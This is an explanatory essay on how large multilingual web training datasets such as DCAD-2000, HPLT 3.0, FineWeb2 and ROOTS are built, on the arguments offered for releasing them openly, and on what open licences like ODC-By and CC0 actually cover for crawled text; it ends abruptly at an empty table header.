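# Ethical responsibilities in releasing large multilingual web datasets built from other open corpora

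## How large multilingual web datasets are built from one another

A multilingual web dataset is a collection of text from public web pages in many languages. Researchers build these datasets mainly to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting text and need trillions of words of it. The largest open datasets run to tens of terabytes, and the universities, companies and non-profit groups that release them let anyone download them for free.

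Few groups that release large multilingual web datasets crawl the web themselves. Most start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a US non-profit of the same name has been collecting since 2008. Many start from datasets that other groups have already made from Common Crawl. An upstream corpus is a dataset that supplies text to another, and a derived dataset is one made by filtering, merging or annotating upstream corpora.

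Two 2025 releases illustrate the two approaches. DCAD-2000, from Tsinghua University with partners in Munich and the Chinese company Modelbest, combines three existing corpora with some new Common Crawl text and covers 2,282 languages. HPLT 3.0, from the European academic consortium High-Performance Language Technologies, is built from raw web archives and covers nearly 200 languages.

### What Common Crawl collects

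Common Crawl reports more than 300 billion pages in its archive and adds three to five billion each month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the crawler does not log in to websites, so it misses much of social media. The pages it does collect include blogs, Wikipedia, eBay listings, European Union websites and fan encyclopaedias. English usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl, and the rest is divided very unevenly among thousands of languages. Many of these are low-resource languages, meaning that little digital text exists for training models in them.

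*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists the three forms in which Common Crawl publishes its data. WARC files hold raw server responses, WAT files hold metadata, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from the pages. OSCAR, an older multilingual corpus, starts from the WET files, while many newer projects extract the text themselves from the WARC files. The same web page can therefore appear in two datasets with somewhat different wording.

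### From crawl to release

FineWeb2 is a good example because it is the largest single source of data in DCAD-2000 and its makers explain each step. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the Swiss university EPFL and Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing datasets, processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024.

The FineWeb2 team first dropped pages whose addresses appeared on a blocklist of adult sites, then used a program called Trafilatura to extract the main text from the remaining pages, leaving out menus, scripts and cookie notices. About 40% of the resulting documents had already been classified as English for an earlier project, FineWeb, so FineWeb2 began with the other 60%.

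Next, the team used GlotLID, language identification software with labels for 1,880 languages, to guess the language of each document. If the software has no label for a language, texts in that language are either dropped or labeled as another language. GlotLID also gives a confidence score with each guess, and the team set a separate cut-off for each language at the median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

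Errors in language identification hurt small languages most. If even a tiny fraction of a large language's billions of pages are mislabeled as a related language that has only a few thousand, the mislabeled pages can outnumber the real ones. Penedo and colleagues write that false positives sometimes account for more than 90% of a low-resource corpus. To catch these errors, the team compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in others. In roughly a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the words on that language's list. For those languages, the team discarded such documents unless the web address indicated the language.

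Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents, which are common because crawlers revisit pages and websites copy each other. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers computed from its runs of five consecutive words. The more runs two documents share, the more likely their numbers are to match. The team arranged the numbers in 14 groups of eight and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers in any one group matched. If *s* is the share of runs that two documents have in common, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% for documents that share half their runs, 77% at three quarters and over 99% at nine tenths. The team kept one document from each cluster of duplicates and recorded how many copies there were.

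Filtering then removes documents that look like junk on simple measurements, such as how often words repeat or how many lines end in punctuation. The same thresholds don't suit every language, because ordinary prose measures differently in each. Chinese words are short, for example, and German ones long. Penedo and colleagues computed thresholds from each language's own statistics, often taken from its Wikipedia, and trained 207 small models in nine test languages to find the best way of setting them. All these filters are designed to select text that makes better models, not to detect whether a text is private or whether its author would object to the copying.

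Some builders annotate the documents, attaching labels that let users make their own selection. HPLT 3.0 has quality scores, labels for the type of writing in 104 languages, and marks where a tool detected personal data (information about an identified or identifiable person, even if it is public). The last step is packaging, in which the builders compress the documents, split them into files, put them on a server and state a licence. This is often a packaging licence, which covers the selection, arrangement and annotations of a dataset but not the texts in it.

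### The layers of DCAD-2000

*DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) builds on existing corpora. FineWeb2 supplies 47.5% of its documents. The team extracted another 39.3% from Common Crawl snapshots of May to November 2024, using FineWeb2's published code. Nearly 87% of the documents therefore went through essentially the same pipeline, and any problems it misses are likely to remain in the dataset unless the later cleaning catches them. MaLA supplies 11.1%, and the remaining 2% or so is English text from FineWeb.

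In *EMMA-500*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) compiled MaLA from many existing datasets in 939 languages. These include CC100, which comes from Common Crawl snapshots of 2018; Glot500, a corpus of more than 500 languages; and Bloom Library, a collection of books in several hundred languages. They describe a full check of every source as impractical and fixed problems as they found them, such as records that contained only dates and times in a collection of languages of Russia. For languages that their identification software did not support, they trusted the source's label.

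Now take a Swahili news article that Common Crawl fetched in 2018 and fetched again in the summer of 2024. It can reach DCAD-2000 in at least three ways:

- The 2018 copy goes into CC100, from CC100 into MaLA, and from MaLA into DCAD-2000.
- The 2018 copy also passes FineWeb2's filters and arrives with FineWeb2.
- The 2024 copy arrives with the newly extracted text.

Each upstream corpus was deduplicated separately, and Shen and colleagues say they chose sources that complement one another. But the build steps they describe don't include deduplication across the four sources, so all three copies may well be in the finished dataset, each trimmed slightly differently.

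The copies also differ in provenance, the record of where a document came from and under what terms. Tracing the first copy back to the newspaper means going through MaLA and CC100, and each project's team decided separately what to record. Even the document counts are hard to reconcile. MaLA's 11.1% share of DCAD-2000's 8.63 billion documents is about 958 million, yet Ji and colleagues count 824 million in MaLA. Shen and colleagues may have used a less processed version of MaLA (it has four versions) or counted before their own cleaning.

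That cleaning is the new part of DCAD-2000. For every document Shen and colleagues computed eight numbers:

- the word count;
- the shares of repeated characters, repeated words, special characters, very common words and offensive words;
- the confidence of the language identification;
- a perplexity score, which measures how surprising the text is to a simple model trained on Wikipedia in that language.

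They then looked for outliers with an algorithm called Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the documents at random values of these numbers until each document is isolated. Unusual documents tend to need fewer splits. The anomaly score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is the average number of splits a document needed and *c* is the number expected for a collection of that size. A document that takes the expected number scores 0.5, and more unusual documents score closer to 1. They rejected documents above a cut-off, about 7.69% of the total. The sample code on the download page, OpenBMB's *DCAD-2000* (2025), selects files with "keep" in their names, which suggests that the rejected documents can also be downloaded.

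Most of the 2,282 languages had no Wikipedia model, so their perplexity score is set at 500. The download page shows one example, a 16-word text from Bloom Library in Ghotuo, a language of Nigeria. By the figures on the same page, 2,003 of the languages have fewer than 100,000 documents each, while the 20 largest together hold about seven billion, roughly four fifths of the total.

### HPLT 3.0 and the other corpora

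HPLT 3.0 (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) has fewer layers. Its sources were about 3.3 petabytes of Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020 and 57 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2025, 7.2 petabytes in total. The finished release is about 50 terabytes, or 0.7% of that. It holds some 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), slightly more than half of them English. HPLT announced it as 29 billion documents in 198 combinations of language and script. HPLT 3.0 takes no text from FineWeb2 or MaLA, but it draws on Common Crawl snapshots from the same years, so it must contain many of the same pages.

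*CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is closer to DCAD-2000 in method. It merged four editions of OSCAR with mC4, which Google had made from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. OSCAR also came from Common Crawl, and the combined pool had 13.5 billion documents before cleaning. MADLAD-400, also from Google, comes directly from Common Crawl.

| Dataset | Size | Languages | Source of the text | Stated licence |
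|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 20 TB, 5 billion documents | 1,868 language–script pairs, without English | Common Crawl, 2013–2024 | ODC-By |
| MaLA | 74 billion words, 824 million documents | 939 | Many existing datasets, including CC100 and Glot500 | ODC-By |
| CulturaX | 27 TB, 6.3 trillion tokens | 167 | mC4 and OSCAR | Terms of mC4 and OSCAR |
| MADLAD-400 | 3 trillion tokens | 419 | Common Crawl | ODC-By |
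| HPLT 3.0 | About 50 TB compressed, 30 trillion tokens, 29 billion documents | 198 language–script pairs | Internet Archive and Common Crawl | CC0 for packaging and annotations only |
| DCAD-2000 | 46.72 TB, 8.63 billion documents | 2,282 | FineWeb2, MaLA, FineWeb, new Common Crawl text | Promise to follow the terms of its sources |

The Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By) lets anyone reuse a database if they credit it. Hugging Face lists this license for the FineWeb datasets, and MaLA's download page, *mala-monolingual-dedup* from MaLA-LM, lists it too. CC0, from Creative Commons, lets a publisher give up its own rights in a work. HPLT (2023) applies CC0 to the packaging of its data and disclaims ownership of the text.

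The sizes in the table are only a rough guide. FineWeb2's makers put it at 20 terabytes, while *Fineweb-2*, an entry in a Danish government catalogue, lists roughly 8 terabytes compressed. *A Survey of Large Language Models for European Languages* (2024) reports three trillion tokens for MADLAD-400, but Oepen and colleagues, who split text into tokens with different software, count 4.4 trillion. HPLT 3.0 looks barely bigger than DCAD-2000 in terabytes, yet it has more than three times as many documents. HPLT reports 112 trillion characters, and since each character takes at least one byte, the uncompressed text must take up at least 112 terabytes.

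HPLT 3.0 still appears to be the largest open multilingual release as of early December 2026. *ÜberWeb* (2026) concerns a 20-trillion-token dataset. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes about 7.1 trillion tokens of machine translation into 36 languages, all from one sample of 155 million English documents in a Common Crawl derivative. Translation adds another layer of derivation, since nobody wrote the text in the language it now appears in. Oepen and colleagues have announced HPLT 4.0, a release of close to 500 terabytes that would contain the documents before deduplication and filtering, but it does not seem to be out yet.

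### Who is affected

The people who wrote the text have the most obvious stake, and they mostly don't know that their writing is in a dataset. For small languages, they can be a narrow group. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language–script pairs, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The writers there are largely Bible translators and volunteer encyclopaedia editors.

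Other people are named in the text without having written any of it, for example in a local news story or a list of race results. They had no say in the original publication or the later copies. Site owners pay for the servers that crawlers visit, and some would rather refuse crawlers. Language communities have a partly collective interest, because a dataset may be the only material outsiders use to build software in their language, and it may include text in another language mislabeled as theirs.

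Model builders are the intended users, and they take on some of the responsibility for the data. Oepen and colleagues write that users must make sure their own use complies with local law. Hosts' storage limits can also determine where a dataset is kept. Because of these limits, OpenBMB, the open-source community that publishes DCAD-2000, moved the data for its 20 largest languages from Hugging Face to another storage service in November 2025, so a complaint about a German or Indonesian page now concerns a different server from one about a Ghotuo page.

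Shen and colleagues deal with all of this in one paragraph. They say they will release the data so that the community can study it and will follow the open-source policies of the datasets they used. They believe the result poses no greater societal risk than existing multilingual datasets do. Oepen and colleagues argue at greater length that many smaller languages have no other source of text on this scale, but concede that much of the content is under copyright or under terms that do not allow redistribution. Do the benefits to research and to small languages justify publishing text without asking the people who wrote it? What do the open terms of an upstream corpus cover if its publisher never owned the text? Can a dataset made from public datasets create new risks?

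## The reasons builders give for open release

Shen and colleagues put their one-paragraph ethics statement in the last appendix of their paper. It argues for release in four steps:

1. The cleaning method filters out potentially toxic documents.
2. A fine-grained analysis of 46.72 terabytes is very difficult, so the team releases the data for the community to explore.
3. The sources are open, and the team follows their open-source policies, which helps research and limits ethical risks.
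4. The dataset therefore poses no greater societal risks than existing multilingual datasets.

The claim about toxic documents is weak because the cleaning detects unusual text, not toxic text. Only one of its eight measurements concerns offensive language: the share of a document's words that appear on lists of profane or toxic terms. An essay that argues politely for expelling a minority would score close to zero on that measurement, and Isolation Forest could classify it as normal.

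The team also had one reader per language check 100 kept and 100 rejected documents in English, Chinese, German, Japanese and French. The readers rated 83.4% of the kept documents as good and 4.4% as bad, but "good" meant coherent and meaningful, so the polite essay would have passed too. If the rejected documents are also online, as the file names suggest, the cleaning has sorted the text but left all of it available.

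Shen and colleagues treat the size of their dataset as a reason to publish it, because many people together can examine what one team cannot. The argument has some merit, since no single group can read 2,282 languages. But a team that can't check its data would normally have a reason to hold it back, and by the time somebody reports a problem, many others will have copies. The dataset's download page showed 11,748 downloads in a single month.

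Shen and colleagues published the paper in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Some of their answers on the conference's author checklist are more confident than their ethics statement. One question is about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse, and its examples include scraped datasets. They answered that the question did not apply because the paper "poses no such risks", which is an absolute claim, whereas the ethics statement only compares DCAD-2000 with other datasets.

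The team wrote about licences: "We politely cited the existing assets and read their usage license." They did not name any licence, although under the conference's guidance authors should name each one and, for scraped data, give the copyright and terms of the source. Authors should also discuss whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose material they use, but the team mentioned only documentation. The team referred readers to Section 7 for the work's limitations, but the paper's main text ends with Section 6.

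Thin documentation is common at NeurIPS. In a blog post about the track, the conference reports low adoption of its responsible AI metadata and concludes that authors need clearer instructions for documenting provenance, biases, limitations and societal impacts.

Oepen and colleagues also decide to release HPLT 3.0 openly, although the rights to their data are much less clear. They concede that, besides the copyrighted text, another large part of the data never had explicit terms. They weigh this against the needs of smaller languages and of research, which often requires tens of billions of words. They also point out that the best-known datasets come from companies outside Europe, while HPLT is a publicly funded European project.

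Oepen and colleagues then list what they did to limit the harm, such as applying websites' crawling refusals to older material, dropping documents with leaked passwords and accepting take-down requests. They weigh the benefits of release against its harms, though a reader may think they give the benefits too much weight. The DCAD-2000 statement mentions hardly any harms.

### The text is already public

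Both teams rely partly on the argument that the text was already public, so one more copy of it reveals nothing new. Shen and colleagues stress that their sources are open. Oepen and colleagues note that Common Crawl is publicly available and that the Internet Archive, whose crawls are not, agreed to the redistribution of datasets made from them. That agreement came from the organisation that copied the pages, not from the people who wrote them.

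The best-known reply comes from a dispute over Facebook data. In 2008 a group of sociologists released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire class of students at an American college. They had removed the names and did not identify the college, but Michael Zimmer, who studies internet ethics, and others soon worked out that it was Harvard. One of the sociologists defended the project by saying that the team had used only information available on Facebook. Zimmer disputed this in a 2010 article, "But the data is already public". The project's research assistants came from the same college, so they may have been able to see profiles that students had opened to other members of the college but not to the public.

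The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what goes wrong in such cases. It describes any flow of information by five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. Each social setting has norms for these. A new flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from, even if the information was never secret.

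Suppose a woman describes her illness in an open support forum. Anyone can read the post, but she wrote it for other patients, and she can delete it later. Once the post is in a dataset, anyone who wants to train a model can use it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. HPLT 3.0, released in 2025, includes crawls from 2012, so it may well contain pages that were public when crawled but that their authors took down more than a decade before the release.

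This objection has limits, though, because much of the web is not like a support forum. Using HPLT 3.0's labels for type of writing, Oepen and colleagues find that narrative text, especially news reports, is usually the most common. In the larger European languages, persuasive text, particularly descriptions of things for sale, is at least as common. A shop wants as many people as possible to read its product descriptions, so contextual integrity gives nobody a reason to object to another copy, although copyright might. The "already public" argument therefore works for only some kinds of text. A builder could use labels like HPLT's to roughly separate personal writing from advertising and treat the personal writing more cautiously.

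### Others can check open data

A second reason is that outsiders can examine an open dataset and repeat experiments on it. Most companies don't share their training data. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, complain that teams keep most such datasets private, which holds back research. They also list published analyses of several open datasets, including OSCAR, Google's C4 and BookCorpus, a collection of books.

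Open release lets builders compare their datasets with others, as the HPLT project did. Oepen and colleagues trained small models, with 2.15 billion parameters each, on 100 billion tokens from each of four datasets and compared them on 26 tasks in seven languages. The models trained on MADLAD-400 did best, although it is the oldest and smallest of the four datasets, and those trained on HPLT 3.0 came second. The team presumably hoped its own dataset would do best. It could not have made the comparison if Google had kept MADLAD-400 private.

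The result is also hard to reconcile with a finding by Longxu Dou and others, which Shen and colleagues cite, that more advanced cleaning would remove a further 31% of MADLAD-400. The extra cleaning may matter less than people assume, or it may matter for other languages. Researchers can investigate this because both datasets are available for testing.

Still, these studies could have been done with access limited to researchers. They also mostly concern quality, meaning whether the text makes better models. Whether the text exposes or harms the people in it has to be studied separately, and a dataset can be open for years without anyone doing so.

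However, restricting access to researchers would shut out other people who might want to know whether a dataset contains their text. A journalist, a novelist or the woman from the support forum has at least as much reason to look as a computer scientist does. A public search page might be enough for them, since they want to find particular passages and have no use for terabytes of other people's writing.

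### Spreading a capability that a few companies hold

Oepen and colleagues want to "democratize" the making of datasets and language models. Turning raw web archives into good training data takes computing power and expertise that mostly large companies have. A public project that does this work and gives away the result lets universities and small firms start from the same data.

One problem is that the corporate datasets the builders name, C4, FineWeb, MADLAD-400 and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, are also free to download. The companies instead controlled how the datasets were built, for example which languages to include and what counted as good text. HPLT weakens that control by publishing its whole pipeline along with the data. But someone who only wants a lot of English text gains little, because HPLT 3.0 has about 16 trillion tokens of English and FineWeb already has 17 trillion.

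Far more people can store 50 terabytes of data than can train a model on all of it. The files fit on a few large hard drives, and a connection of one gigabit per second could download them in under five days. Oepen and colleagues used about 3,000 GPU hours on a European supercomputer to train each of their small test models on 100 billion tokens. HPLT 3.0 has 300 times as many tokens, so one pass over all of it with a model of the same size would take about 900,000 GPU hours, which is more than a century on a single GPU. Leading models are far larger and would need even more.

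Shen and colleagues had limited computing resources themselves. They built DCAD-2000, a 46-terabyte dataset, but could not fully train even existing models on samples of it. They instead tested it with low-rank adaptation, which takes less computation because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The organisations that can use all of such a dataset are therefore mostly the companies whose lead it is supposed to reduce. This doesn't defeat the argument, since those companies could build something similar from Common Crawl anyway and gain less from the release than a university does. A single small language also needs far less storage and computing. HPLT 3.0 has 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, which would be about five gigabytes of compressed files if Basque takes up its proportional share. One pass with the same small model would take about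 100 GPU hours, which a student could manage. Oepen and colleagues trained separate models for nearly 60 languages, including a series with only 275 million parameters each, partly so that others could run them cheaply.

The democratisation argument is strongest for languages that make up a tiny fraction of the data and weakest for English.

### Saving computation

Reuse also avoids the waste of every university repeating the same work. Oepen and colleagues had petabytes of archives to process. Even with help from computing centres in three countries, they had to limit the processing, and for English, Russian and Chinese they searched for duplicates only within each crawl.

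DCAD-2000 is a good example of what a small team can do with other people's work. Shen and colleagues measured their cleaning time at 12 to 15 minutes per million documents. At that rate, a single task would take 80 to 100 days to clean the roughly 9.3 billion documents they started with, but they could run up to 100 tasks at once. The effort seems to have been worthwhile. In a test of sorting texts by topic, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 26.4% on the languages with the least data after further training on DCAD-2000, compared with 17.2% after training on FineWeb2.

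But reuse may not require publishing the text again. About 61% of the documents in DCAD-2000 came from FineWeb2, MaLA and FineWeb, which were already online. For these documents, the team contributed the eight measurements and the decision to keep or reject each one. It could have published only those, with document identifiers, and let users fetch the text from the upstream corpora. Such a list for the whole dataset would probably take up less than a terabyte.

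The list would be less convenient, since users would have to download several corpora and match them up. If one of those corpora changed or vanished, nobody could repeat the experiments exactly. But if FineWeb2's makers removed a page at its author's request, users of the list would lose the page too, whereas it would remain in a full copy. The saving in computation alone does not settle the choice, because a list saves nearly as much as a full copy. Whether removing pages matters more than convenience and repeatability depends on how often upstream corpora actually remove them.

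### Good intentions

Oepen and colleagues write that "our intentions are good" and see web-scale resources as digital public goods. There is no reason to doubt them, and hardly any builder of an open dataset seems to be motivated by money. But the sociologists who released the Facebook data meant well too. The builders' wish to help small languages does nothing for a person whose medical history turns up in their dataset. Their good intentions also don't guarantee those of the people who download the files, whom the builders usually don't know.

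Intentions matter as evidence of what a team will do when something goes wrong, and the best sign of them is work the team could have skipped. For the Internet Archive material, Oepen and colleagues collected every version of each site's robots.txt, the file in which a website refuses crawlers, from the period of a crawl and applied all the refusals together. This left them with less data and no benefit except respecting site owners' wishes, so it is a much better reason to trust the project than the sentence about good intentions.

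### BigScience and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience, an earlier project, put much more of its effort into deciding what to collect and who should have it. It began in May 2021 as a one-year collaboration of more than a thousand researchers from 60 countries, led by people at Hugging Face. It set out to train an open language model comparable in size to GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, and to handle the data responsibly from the start. Laurençon and colleagues describe the resulting corpus, ROOTS, which has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

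Four working groups dealt with governance, sourcing, privacy and law. The organisers chose languages mainly according to which communities took part, because they wanted people who could judge the text. At events held with local groups such as Masakhane, a network for African language technology, participants compiled a catalogue of 252 sources. They also suggested several hundred websites. The catalogued sources, the suggested websites and computer code made up 62% of the corpus. The corpus included enough information to trace each document to its source.

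The other 38% was web text from OSCAR, but only in 13 languages for which native speakers could help set the filters. The speakers chose the cut-offs and wrote lists of flagged words aimed at pornographic spam. The organisers asked them to avoid general terms for sexuality. The filters removed between 5.2% of the documents in Basque and 48.8% in Bengali. The team also blanked out email addresses, phone numbers, social media handles and similar details.

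Laurençon and colleagues released a large part of ROOTS only to people who commit to the project's ethical charter, and planned to release the rest according to the licence and governance needs of each source. In a separate 2022 paper, Yacine Jernite and other members of BigScience proposed an international structure in which several parties would jointly manage language data.

The careful process behind ROOTS needed a thousand participants, whereas DCAD-2000 had seven authors. It also produced a much smaller corpus, about one twenty-ninth the size of DCAD-2000, with 46 human languages instead of 2,282. Despite the work with Masakhane, African languages other than Arabic make up only 0.4 gigabytes of ROOTS. The process also didn't prevent a pipeline bug that left the code portion with only files under the GPL, a software licence that requires derived works to stay under the same terms.

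ROOTS also fell short of consent. The team took the suggested websites' pages from Common Crawl's archive, and a community's recommendation of a newspaper did not amount to permission from the newspaper. The people who wrote the pages in OSCAR had no more say than those whose pages are in DCAD-2000. Although the project was built around governance, it still used web-crawled text to reach the scale it needed. Laurençon and colleagues explain that without this text they would have been about a third short of the data needed to make the best use of their computing budget. Leaving it out would also have made their model hard to compare with earlier ones.

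BigScience nonetheless achieved a lot. It trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a corpus whose parts it had documented one by one, and it released tools that later builders have used. Shen and colleagues modelled their eight measurements partly on the ROOTS filters, but they took their lists of offensive words from existing collections and replaced the native speakers' judgement with an algorithm. These changes allowed the method to expand from 13 languages to more than 2,000, but they also mean that, for most of those languages, quite possibly nobody who reads the language has ever looked at the data.

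### Public release or access for researchers

ROOTS shows that builders can share a dataset without letting everyone download it, so a reason for sharing is not always a reason for public release. Scrutiny and replication are mostly reasons to give researchers access and to give writers some way to search for their own text. Reuse saves computing, which is a reason to share with anyone who would otherwise repeat the work, but a list of annotations would be enough where the upstream text is still online. The "already public" argument supports release to everyone only for text whose writers wanted it to spread.

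Democratisation differs from the other reasons because the people it is meant to help are often the ones access controls would keep out. Someone who wants to build a Lao spelling checker in the evenings may have no university to vouch for them and may not bother with an application form in English. A builder who wants people like this to have the data has to release it openly. They can afford to work with the files for small languages. The same argument gives almost no reason to release English data openly, since plenty of open English text already exists.

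A builder could open the small-language files to everyone and restrict the largest files to approved users. But the text in the small-language files often comes from a handful of sites. Their authors are easier to identify than those of English web pages, and mistakes are harder for people outside the community to notice.

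## What an open licence on a web corpus covers

A builder that releases files openly has to set terms for their use, but it can license only the rights it holds. The copyright in a web page normally belongs to its author or to the website. An open licence on a web corpus is therefore normally a packaging licence, which covers the builder's own work but not the texts.

In *A FineWeb Datasheet*, Hugging Face reproduces a FineWeb entry with nine fields. One is a paragraph from the recipe site allrecipes.co.uk about a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée. Five, such as the web address and the crawl date, come from Common Crawl. Hugging Face computed the language, a confidence score for it and a token count. It can license those three values, if the law protects such bare facts at all, and its arrangement of billions of similar entries, but not the paragraph from the recipe site.

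Common Crawl couldn't have given Hugging Face that permission either. In *Inquiry About Accessing Common Crawl Data for Commercial Use*, Nayak (2025) wrote to Common Crawl that he understood its data to be under CC BY 4.0, a licence that allows any reuse with credit. Jen English replied for Common Crawl that other people own the copyright in all the web content, and that "we do not and cannot offer a license to the crawled page contents". In a submission to a UK government consultation, Common Crawl estimated that its data makes up 70–90% of the training tokens of nearly all large language models, so most of the text used to train them comes from an archive whose publisher cannot license it.

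Some recent builders explicitly license only their own contributions. *ICJ-Graph* (2026) is a collection of documents from the International Court of Justice, with a map of which documents cite which. It states, "We license only the components that we created," and applies CC BY to the citation map and the processing of the documents, but grants no licence over the underlying documents. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) went further in *RefinedGAW*, which covers 122 million documents from German university websites. They published an index, annotations and a tool for fetching the originals, but not the texts themselves, so they don't need a licence to distribute the texts. Their CC BY licence covers the index and metadata but not the source documents.

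*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus made up only of public-domain and openly licensed works, so its users get their permission from the original rights holders. Web corpora like DCAD-2000 and HPLT 3.0 don't select pages this way.

### The wording of ODC-By

FineWeb2 and MaLA are released under ODC-By, which, according to its preamble, governs "the rights over the Database, and not the contents of the Database individually". The full text is in the SPDX licence catalogue under *Open Data Commons Attribution License v1.0*.

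Section 2.2 gives examples of what copyright in a database is likely to cover: its structure, tables, indexes and field names. Under Section 2.4, the individual items may be subject to copyright, privacy, data protection and personality rights, none of which the publisher licenses. For example, each photograph in a database of images could have a separate licence.

Section 3.1 is easy to misread as permission to republish the texts, because it permits "Extraction and Re-utilisation of the whole or a Substantial part of the Contents", including for commercial use. Those terms come from the database right, an EU right that protects investment in assembling a database and is separate from copyright in its contents. The holder of a database right can stop others from copying out a large part of the database or making it public. The publisher gives up that power in section 3.1, but a newspaper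 whose articles are in the database gives up none of its rights.

ODC-By requires anyone who publishes the database or a derived version to do so under the same licence, include the licence or a link to it, and keep existing notices intact (section 4.2). They may not add further restrictions (section 4.4). Licence inheritance, the practice of releasing a derived dataset under the terms of its upstream corpora, is therefore mandatory. Shen and colleagues' general promise to follow their sources' policies does not meet this requirement unless the files also include ODC-By or a link to it.

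Under section 7.1, the publisher disclaims any implied warranty of title or non-infringement, which means it doesn't guarantee that it holds the rights it is licensing or that using the database won't infringe anyone else's rights.

ODC-By makes more sense for a publisher that owns its contents, such as a museum whose staff wrote its catalogue. Open Data Commons, the project behind ODC-By, says publishers may add their own licence for the contents, and it offers a ready-made one, the *Database Contents License (DbCL) v1.0*. The museum can use both licences. A web corpus builder doesn't own the text it collects and can't add a contents licence, so the contents stay unlicensed.

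People can easily miss that an open database licence does not cover the texts in the database. The plain-language summary from Open Data Commons lists freedoms to share, create from and adapt "the database", and most people would assume that a database of text includes the text. In *Licensing*, a thread on the discussion page of a dataset derived from FineWeb, the user jiaruic asked which licence applied. The maintainer answered that most of the data came from FineWeb and "should have that license". The user then asked for a licence file to simplify legal review at companies, and the maintainer added one. A company lawyer can learn about database rights from that file, but not who owns the individual texts, such as recipes.

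### Common Crawl's terms

Hugging Face also requires users of the FineWeb datasets to follow Common Crawl's Terms of Use. The Danish catalogue entry for *Fineweb-2* repeats this condition in its statement on provenance. The licence tag on the dataset's own download page lists only "odc-by", so people who search for datasets by licence can easily overlook Common Crawl's terms.

Common Crawl's guidance has changed over the years. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* from the time of its first crawler, Common Crawl told users that they generally could not republish the crawled data unless fair use allowed it. Fair use is the rule in US law that permits some copying without permission. Users also had to respect the terms of the crawled sites. Under that guidance, a derived dataset of full texts would have depended on fair use.

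Common Crawl's later *Frequently asked questions*, which lists network addresses as of November 2024, contains neither rule. Common Crawl now says it applies "as few restrictions as possible", mainly to prevent abusive or illegal use. Its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, says the archive "can be used by anyone".

Common Crawl's guidance therefore no longer contains a general ban on republishing, but it does not give permission either. English's reply to Nayak dates from March 2025, after the change of crawler and well after the revision of the legal documents that Common Crawl announced in its *March/April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). A builder who wants to republish a newspaper article still needs the legal basis that Common Crawl used to insist on, because the newspaper owns the copyright.

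Most downloaders probably haven't noticed that the Terms of Use also require users to indemnify Common Crawl, its directors and its staff, which means covering their costs, damages, fines and reasonable lawyers' fees. A student who downloads the Basque part of FineWeb2 from Hugging Face has never dealt with Common Crawl, which supplied the text, and it's unclear whether a line in a datasheet could bind the student to this obligation.

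On the project's mailing list, its engineer Sebastian (2018) confirmed that the terms did not exclude commercial use. The researcher Hanna (2022) later asked for documentation in *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl*, and another member of the list replied that the terms prohibited mining personally identifiable information. He advised anyone training models on a large scale to consult their own lawyers.

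Since March 2024, Common Crawl has tracked changes to its terms in a public repository, so dataset builders can record which version applied on the day they downloaded the data. If they write "Subject to Common Crawl's Terms of Use" without a date, users have to guess which version they mean.

### Other terms for crawled text

HPLT takes a simpler approach, applying CC0 to the packaging and making no claim to the text. CC0 is more generous than ODC-By because users of the packaging don't have to give credit, but HPLT grants no rights to the text. A footnote in the licence makes users responsible for complying with all applicable law, including the EU's copyright directive and data protection regulation. HPLT's licence is harder to misread than ODC-By because its one-sentence statement about ownership comes first, while ODC-By's is in section 2.4.

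The LINDAT (2024) Web Crawl Licence is much stricter than HPLT's licence, which is hosted by the same Czech repository for language data. LINDAT explains that a crawl is too large for anyone to ask every copyright owner for permission. Users may therefore work with the data only for "research and development" of systems that process language, retrieve information or understand documents. A company developing a search product could plausibly qualify, since the research need not be academic. Users may publish short excerpts and linguistic analyses, provided nobody could reconstruct the collection from them, but may share the collection only with people who have signed the same agreement. LINDAT says it limits use to reduce the risk of legal action by copyright owners. If an owner does take action, the user is liable.

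OpenWebSearch.eu, an EU-funded project building a European web index, also distributes plain text from web pages. Its *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)* (2024) allows access for personal, non-commercial and research purposes. Users must follow the terms of each page's owner, respect robots.txt and obtain any permissions they need. The project can revoke access at any time for any reason, and users then have seven days to confirm in writing that they have deleted all copies.

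OpenRAIL licences, a family of "responsible AI" licences, restrict what people do with the data rather than who may have it. Vytautas Magnus University's *NewGenLTU openRAIL-D license* (2026), written for publicly funded Lithuanian datasets, lets people train models and develop other language technology. An attachment prohibits uses such as weapons, law enforcement, discrimination and the extraction of personal data. Anyone who redistributes the dataset must pass on the restrictions. Models trained on the dataset must have "adequate limitations" to keep personal information out of their output.

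| Terms | What users may do | Main conditions | What users must deal with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
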